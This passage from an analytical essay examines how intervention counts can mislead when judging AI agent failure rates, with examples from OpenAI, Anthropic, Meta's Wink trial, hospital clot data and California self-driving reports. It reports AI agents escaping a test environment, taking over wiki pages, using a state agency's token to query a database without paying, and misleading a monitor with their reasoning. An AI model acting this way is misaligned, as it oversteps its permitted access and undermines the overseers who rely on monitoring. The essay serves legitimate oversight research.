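| False tip to the police | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |
| Escape from a test environment | September 20 | September 20 | Minutes |

The delays seem to shrink over the year, but they would tend to shrink even if detection had not improved, because the failures that take longest to find are not yet in the data. A failure from September that takes seven months to find won't appear in any table until April 2027.

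The same problem affects estimates of the typical delay. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, collected 59 publicly reported incidents up to October 30. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a median of 70 days from an agent's first harmful action to the disclosure. An incident that began on September 1 could be on that list only if the company disclosed it within 59 days. The true median is therefore probably longer, and it would be longer still if it included incidents that companies never disclose.

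Disclosure can also come long after discovery. OpenAI's agents began writing to a German wiki on May 24 and took over pages of it, and an outside moderator noticed them in June, as SiliconANGLE reports. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Employees told Reuters they had known for weeks, while OpenAI didn't say in its statement when it had found out, according to Fortune (2026). A study of how quickly people notice failures needs the date of discovery, but news reports often contain only the date of disclosure.

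If delays follow a regular pattern, a team can correct for them. Suppose a search team eventually finds 20 failures from each month: eight in the month they occur, six a month later, four after two months and two after three. At the end of August, its records look like this.

| Month of failure | Found in May | Found in June | Found in July | Found in August | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
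| May | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| June | | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| July | | | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| August | | | | 8 | 8 |

Failures appear to have fallen by 60% since May. To correct the August figure, the team works out how much the earlier totals grew over time.

1. In the month after the failures, the totals for May, June and July grew from 24 to 42, a factor of 1.75.
2. In the following month, the totals for May and June grew from 28 to 36, a factor of about 1.29.
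3. In the third month, the total for May grew from 18 to 20, a factor of about 1.11.

Multiplying August's eight failures by all three factors gives 20, so there has been no improvement. Insurers use this calculation, called the chain-ladder method, to estimate claims that customers haven't yet made.

The method assumes that newer failures will be found at the same pace as older ones, and a sudden search breaks that assumption. If the team makes a special search of the May records in August and finds 10 more failures, the third factor rises from 1.11 to 1.67, and the estimates for June, July and August all rise from 20 to 30. Those estimates will be right only if the team later searches the other months as thoroughly and they contain as many hidden failures. The searches of 2026 were also sudden, so a delay correction based on them would be unreliable. A team would do better to search every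 month's records again with the same tool and compare the results.

Nor does the correction include failures that nobody will ever find, so the team would still need an estimate of p.

Most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's page happened in May or June. Reporting delay could explain part of the later drop, and so could a search that concentrated on the months around the Hugging Face attack. But the agents may also have failed less often, since OpenAI had blocked internet access during training and testing. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all such work, so recent failures should be found sooner and delay should explain less of the drop. This kind of failure therefore seems likely to have become less common after July, but the number of incidents on the page is not a good measure of how much.

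### Runs without a live supervisor

Most of these failures happened in training or evaluation, often with nobody watching, so they can't be used to estimate p for a person who supervises an agent at work. The agents in Anthropic's four incidents also had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards of released products. Anthropic tested those safeguards on the three main incidents and found that one set of filters would have blocked all three and the automatic approval system in Claude Code would have blocked two. An agent's reasoning misled the offline monitor mentioned earlier.

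In one of the October cases, which is closer to ordinary use, an Anthropic researcher was using Claude for internal work when Claude took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the usual fee. Someone could estimate p by searching many such sessions and comparing the findings with the users' interventions. Outside evaluators may soon be able to make that comparison at OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November to give Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, access to flagged behaviour and intervention records.

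Any such study would also need a deadline for counting a failure as caught. In the September 20 case, California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before people stopped it. On that account, the case would count as a successful intervention under a one-day deadline but as a missed failure under a one-hour deadline, despite the monitor's early flag.

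## Comparing agents when detection differs

A team choosing between two agents doesn't need to know exactly how often either one fails, only which one fails less. Suppose for now that none of the logged interventions is false. Each agent's logged rate, r, is then its failure rate multiplied by the chance that the supervisor catches a failure, so for agents A and B

r_B / r_A = (λ_B / λ_A) × (p_B / p_A).

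If the supervisor catches the same share of both agents' failures, the last ratio is 1 and ranking the agents by their logged failures is correct. Otherwise the ranking can be wrong, as in this invented example with 1,000 sessions per agent.

| Agent | Failures | p | Logged interventions | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 14 |

B has a quarter fewer interventions, yet it fails twice as often and leaves seven times as many failures in the finished work. Rearranging the formula gives a test. B fails less often than A only if

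r_B / r_A < p_B / p_A.

Here the left side is 6/8 = 0.75 and the right side is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so B is the worse agent. With these counts, B would be better only if the supervisor caught more than 60% of its failures.

The difference between counts of eight and six could easily be due to chance, so the team might run both agents for longer. After about 14,000 sessions each, the 95% interval for the ratio of logged rates would typically lie just below 1. This would be good statistical evidence that B draws fewer interventions, but it would also make the team more confident in choosing B, which is the wrong choice.

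This can happen even when the supervisor treats the agents the same. Suppose the supervisor catches 90% of obvious failures and 10% of subtle ones, whichever agent commits them. Over 8,000 sessions per agent, the same values of p can arise as follows.

| Type of failure | A: failures | A: logged | B: failures | B: logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 70 | 63 | 40 | 36 |
| Subtle | 10 | 1 | 120 | 12 |
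| All | 80 | 64 | 160 | 48 |

A team that sorted the entries by type would see that B makes fewer obvious failures but about 12 times as many subtle ones. Sorting works here because p is the same for both agents within each type. It would work less well if B's subtle failures were harder to spot than A's.

False interventions also distort the comparison. If the supervisor also stepped in needlessly 10 times with each agent, the totals in the first example would be 18 and 16, and B's lead would shrink from 25% to 11%. The team should remove the false interventions before taking the ratio.

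The comparison also needs one rule for what counts as an intervention, which is harder to set when one agent asks more questions than the other. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Suppose one agent asks before changing a database and another goes ahead. The user steers the first by answering and the second by interrupting, but only the interruption is counted. The first agent deserves some credit for asking, because the unwanted change never happens, but its user still spent time on the decision. Counting questions in a separate column would show both effects.

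### Hospitals that scan more record more clots

Rates of blood clots after surgery are a common measure of hospital quality in the United States. Doctors use scans to find the clots. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, studied insurance claims for 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots, adjusted for patients' risk. The quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots.

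If clots were equally common among patients at both groups of hospitals, the first group found them 37% as often as the second (5.0/13.5), almost the same gap in detection as between B and A.

The measure may even have ranked hospitals in the wrong order. Bilimoria and colleagues scored hospitals on features that suggest good care, such as size and number of accreditations. The highest-scoring hospitals gave preventive treatment slightly more often than the lowest-scoring ones (95.5% against 93.3%) but recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 patients against 4.8). The lower rate is 75% of the higher, the same ratio as in the example with the two agents. So if a clot was less than 75% as likely to be found at a low-scoring hospital as at a high-scoring one, patients at the low-scoring hospitals actually had clots more often. The study didn't measure detection directly, so it can't confirm a reversal,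 but the differences in scanning make one plausible.

Having more patients with clots appears to explain at most part of why some hospitals scan more. The hospitals that scanned least recorded about 16 clots per 100 scans, compared with about 8 at those that scanned most. If hospitals had scanned more only because more of their patients had clots, the two yields should have been about the same. Chung, Ju and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of hospital factors*, also found that scanning rates depended heavily on factors such as teaching status, the local market and the risk of malpractice suits.

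Critics objected that insurance claims are a poor record of who had a clot. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014) therefore repeated the comparison in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, using clinical data from 208 hospitals. Clot rates still rose with scanning, from 1.13% of patients in the quarter of hospitals that scanned least to 1.92% in the quarter that scanned most. The highest rate was 1.7 times the lowest, compared with 2.7 times in the claims data, so better records may reduce the bias, but they did not remove it. No other hospital characteristic had a significant association with the clot rate.

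Ju and colleagues concluded that a hospital's clot rate should probably not affect public rankings or payments. A hospital could improve its rate by looking for clots less often. Comparing agents across companies has the same weakness, because an agent whose customers read its work carefully will seem to need more correction than one whose customers skim it.

### How unequal detection would have to be

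Teams rarely know p_B/p_A, but they can calculate how low it would have to be to overturn a ranking. Under the test above, that threshold is B's logged rate divided by A's. If A has 40 genuine interventions and B has 20 over the same number of sessions, B's lead disappears when the supervisor is half as likely to catch a failure by B as one by A.

That figure ignores chance variation in the counts. The 95% interval for the ratio of 20 to 40 runs from about 0.29 to 0.86. A cautious team would therefore report that the evidence for B no longer holds if the supervisor is at least 14% less likely to catch B's failures than A's.

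How large a difference in detection is realistic depends on the comparison, but experiments described earlier give some benchmarks. After training on human approval, the models that Wen and colleagues tested received 26 to 44% fewer justified rejections for the same number of errors, a detection ratio of 0.74 to 0.56. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, a ratio of about 0.30. The table shows B's failure rate as a multiple of A's at each of these ratios.

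| B's logged rate relative to A's | Detection ratio 0.74 | Detection ratio 0.56 | Detection ratio 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Any value above 1 means that B is the worse agent. If B's count were 10% lower than A's, it would be misleading in all three cases. If B's count were half of A's, it would still correctly favor B when detection differed by about as much as training changes it, but not when experts supervised A and beginners supervised B. Detection could differ by more than these benchmarks, since the detection ratio for a particular kind of failure could be close to zero.

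A team can sometimes tell which agent is better by measuring p for only one of them. Since p_A can't be higher than 1, B must be better whenever p_B is greater than r_B/r_A. With 40 interventions for A and 20 for B, a p_B of 0.6 would be enough, because B would then have about 33 failures and A at least 40. It therefore makes sense to start with the agent that had fewer interventions. This shortcut is most useful when the counts are far apart. If B had 36 interventions to A's 40, the supervisor would have to catch more than 90% of B's failures for the shortcut to show that B is better.

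The same analysis applies when the supervisor is software. *Wink* compares coding sessions at Meta that used two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Automated classifiers flagged 18.69% of the Sonnet sessions and 13.19% of the Opus sessions for not following instructions. Opus's advantage would disappear if the classifiers' detection rate for these failures was less than 71% as high for Opus as for Sonnet. Opus did worse on infinite loops, where an agent repeats itself without making progress, with 3.59% of sessions flagged against 2.18% for Sonnet.

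The result for loops is probably more reliable than the result for departures from instructions. One sign of a loop is the same tool call three or more times in a row, which should look much the same for either model. A departure from instructions can be subtle, and a more capable model may depart from them in ways that are harder to recognise. Meta required at least 80% of each classifier's flags to be correct, which limits false flags but doesn't measure how many cases the classifiers miss. Engineers may also have chosen the two models for different work.

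### Random assignment and blind audits

When people choose their own agents, one agent may have more expert supervisors or easier tasks than the other. Assigning supervisors and tasks to agents at random removes such differences on average. The team can also have each supervisor work with both agents in random order, so that careful and careless people affect both counts alike. But someone who has learned to look for edited tests with the first agent will also look for them with the second. Hiding the agents' names helps too, because a supervisor who knows that one agent has a good reputation may check its work less.

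Random assignment can't make the agents' failures equally visible. In the first example, the same people could supervise both agents on the same kinds of task and still catch 80% of one agent's failures and 30% of the other's. During the sessions, people may also start to watch less closely when using the agent that seems more reliable. The experiment would correctly show that B causes fewer interventions, but the team still wouldn't know which agent fails less.

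A blind audit of both agents addresses the difference in detection. Auditors review random sessions from each agent without knowing which agent did the work or where supervisors stepped in. The ratio formula applies to auditors too, so they don't have to catch every failure, but they should catch similar shares of both agents' failures. If they caught 95% of A's and 80% of B's, B would appear to fail 1.7 times as often as A instead of the true 2 times, but the ranking would still be right.

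The main obstacle is the amount of work. If 1% of A's sessions and 2% of B's contain a failure, the auditors would need to review about 2,300 sessions per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At half an hour per session, reviewing both agents would take about 2,300 hours.

Planting the same failures in both agents' sessions takes less work. If supervisors notice 28 of the 40 planted in A's sessions and 16 of the 40 in B's, something about B's sessions, such as long output or reassuring reports, is making failures harder to see. This method can't show whether B's own mistakes are also more plausible than A's. If they are, the measured detection ratio of 0.57 (16/28) is too favourable to B.

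### The Wink trial

Meta used random assignment to test *Wink*, a system that runs alongside a coding agent, looks for signs of misbehaviour at regular intervals, and inserts advice when it finds any. For 15 days, Meta split its live traffic evenly between agents with and without the system. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session with Wink. The reported significance level implies a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7.5% for the reduction.

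A small change in detection could explain a reduction this small. If the agents had failed just as often with the system as without it, but engineers had caught 48% of failures instead of 50%, the count would have fallen by about 4%.

There is some reason to think detection stayed the same, because engineers couldn't see the system's advice and so had no direct cue to relax. But they could see the agent's behaviour, which the advice changed. The system targets several problems, including loops and failed tool calls, which are relatively easy to notice. If it mostly removed conspicuous failures, p would drop. This alone would exaggerate an improvement without creating a false one, since there would still be fewer failures. For the agents to have become worse overall, the advice would have to cause new failures that engineers tended to miss. *Wink* acknowledges that the system's effect on misbehaviour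 outside its categories is unknown.

Other measurements support a real but modest improvement. The share of tool calls that failed dropped from 5.29% to 5.07%, and software counts these failures whether or not an engineer notices them. In a separate experiment, the system's detector looked for misbehaviour in two sets of sessions but gave advice in only one. It found misbehaviour in 18.61% of its checks without advice and 15.14% with it. This drop is larger, but the evidence is less independent because the same detector triggered the advice and measured the result. An agent could have stopped the behaviour the detector recognises but continued similar behaviour it misses.

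Sessions also used 5.3% fewer tokens, so interventions per token rose by about 1%. Running time fell by 4.3%, which would leave interventions per minute unchanged, although this fall could be due to chance. If the agent was doing the same jobs in fewer steps, interventions per session is the right measure and engineers were better off. If it was stopping earlier with less done, the count fell partly because there was less work to intervene in. The measures reported from the trial don't include whether the finished work was correct, so they don't show which happened.

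The definition of an intervention could also matter. When an agent has drifted from its instructions, the advice sometimes leads it to end its turn and ask the engineer what to do. *Wink* describes interventions as "a direct measure of human oversight required" but gives no rule for whether answering such a question counts as one. If answers count, the system may have prevented more objections than the 4.2% suggests. Otherwise, some of the oversight may have moved into replies that the count leaves out.

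A blind audit could have helped here if someone had first removed the system's advice from the records, since the advice would reveal which group a session came from. Confirming a 4% improvement would be impractical. The classifiers flagged about 29% of sessions in earlier traffic, and if auditors found failures at a similar rate, they would need to review over 20,000 sessions from each group. But if they reviewed 500 from each and found equal failure rates, they could rule out a hidden increase of more than about six percentage points.

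### Anthropic's figures for Claude Code

Anthropic's comparison of August with December had no random assignment. A 39% fall in p alone would produce the whole drop from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session among its own staff. A fall that large would be striking over four months, but it is no larger than the drops Wen and colleagues measured after training on questions.

The success rate is therefore important as separate evidence. It doubled on the hardest of four task levels, and it should not have risen if the only change had been worse detection.

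How much failures fell depends on the starting success rate. If it rose from 10 to 20%, the share of difficult sessions that failed fell from 90 to 80%, a relative drop of 11%. If it rose from 45 to 90%, the share that failed fell from 55 to 10%, a relative drop of 82%. An increase from 28 to 56% would reduce failures by 39%, the same as the fall in interventions.

Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and it may have relied on the same signals as the intervention count. A session in which the user never objects looks more successful than one full of complaints. In the extreme case, suppose Claude counts a session as successful unless the user objects, only 10% of the hardest tasks truly succeed, and each of the others contains one failure. When p falls from 0.80 to 0.49, the measured success rate doubles from 28% to 56%, although the true rate is still 10%. A sensible judge would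 also look at test results and the state of the code, so this effect probably explains at most part of the doubling.

Claude Code probably became better at difficult tasks. It is less clear that it also failed less often at the other three difficulty levels, because the success figure doesn't cover them. Staff may also have changed what they used it for. Reporting interventions and success rates separately for each level would make the comparison more informative, especially with a blind audit of a few hundred sessions from each month.

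Anthropic found that new users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. As in the hospital study, the agent was the same but the supervisors differed. Closer attention and harder tasks are two possible reasons for the experienced users' higher rate.

Experienced users could also interrupt more often because they intervene differently. New users mostly approve each action before it happens, because Claude Code asks them to by default, and they can refuse a bad action at that point. Users who have switched on automatic approval, as experienced users do more often, have to interrupt instead. If refusals don't count as interruptions, and new users refuse an action in 4% of turns while experienced users never do, both groups intervene in 9% of turns. The newer users also include some who will soon give up on the product, while the experienced users are people who kept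 using it.

At least 19% of all interruptions had reasons that few people would call failures. New and experienced users might differ in this share, but the difference would have to be large to account for the whole gap. If the share among new users was also 19%, about 4% of their turns contained an interruption that may have been prompted by a failure. Experienced users would have the same 4% only if 55% of their interruptions were unrelated to failure.

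The published reasons don't allow a more exact correction. The most common one, at 32%, is "to provide missing technical context or corrections". This category combines corrections, which usually imply a failure, with facts that the agent had no way to know, which don't. The five listed reasons also cover only 68% of interruptions. The share caused by failures could therefore be anywhere between close to zero and 81%, depending on how one classifies the context, the delays and the unlisted reasons.

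### California's disengagement reports

For over a decade, companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report every "disengagement." According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement meant switching off the autonomous mode because of a detected failure of the technology, or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. For cars without a driver, it meant switching off the technology because the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

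The second part of the definition depends on a judgement about what safety required. Suppose two companies have identical cars and drivers, and each has 100 takeovers in 100,000 miles. One reports them all. The other simulates what would have happened if the driver had done nothing, finds that 10 of the takeovers prevented a collision, and reports only those. The second company's cars would appear ten times as reliable. A company could also lower its count by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which might make testing more dangerous.

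Companies also tested under different conditions. The Assembly's paper lists 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver and six with a permit to test without one. Driverless cars covered nearly half of the more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. These cars have no test driver to notice a mistake, so their disengagement count depends more on the car's software and on remote staff.

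Other miles didn't appear in the reports at all. Companies didn't have to report disengagements during commercial operation under a deployment permit, in simulations, on private roads or in other states. A company that moved its most reliable cars into commercial service would leave its harder development work in the test figures. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' annual announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), therefore warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

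Regulations adopted on April 28, 2026 replaced California's disengagement reports. Explaining the change, the California DMV complained of "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". In terms of the ratio formula, companies had been adding different numbers of false interventions to their counts.

Under the California DMV's new rules, a company must report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure that affects the car's ability to drive. The reports are required "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company must include a takeover even if its software predicts that the car would have been fine. Companies must report monthly, starting 120 days after the regulations take effect.

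This removes one source of disagreement but may create another. The new definition covers malfunctions that prevent the system from driving reliably on a sustained basis. A driver might take over because the car misjudged a gap in traffic, even though its equipment was working normally. Some companies may not classify this as a system failure, although the old rule would have covered it if the driver had needed to act for safety.

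The regulations also require reports of some events that don't depend on a test driver's decision, such as a driverless car getting stuck in a traffic lane and needing a person to drive or retrieve it. The California State Assembly notes that the department had known about such cases only from social media and news reports. San Francisco transport officials warned in 2023 that the stops reported to them were probably a fraction of the total, because most reports came late at night, when few people were around to notice.

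Another measure is hard braking during tests. On roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, a company must report any braking that slows the car by 3 metres per second or more and decelerates it faster than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The car's sensors can record this whether or not anyone was watching, which should make detection much more equal between companies. But hard braking isn't always a failure, since a child may have run into the road. The reports also leave out cases where the car should have braked but didn't.
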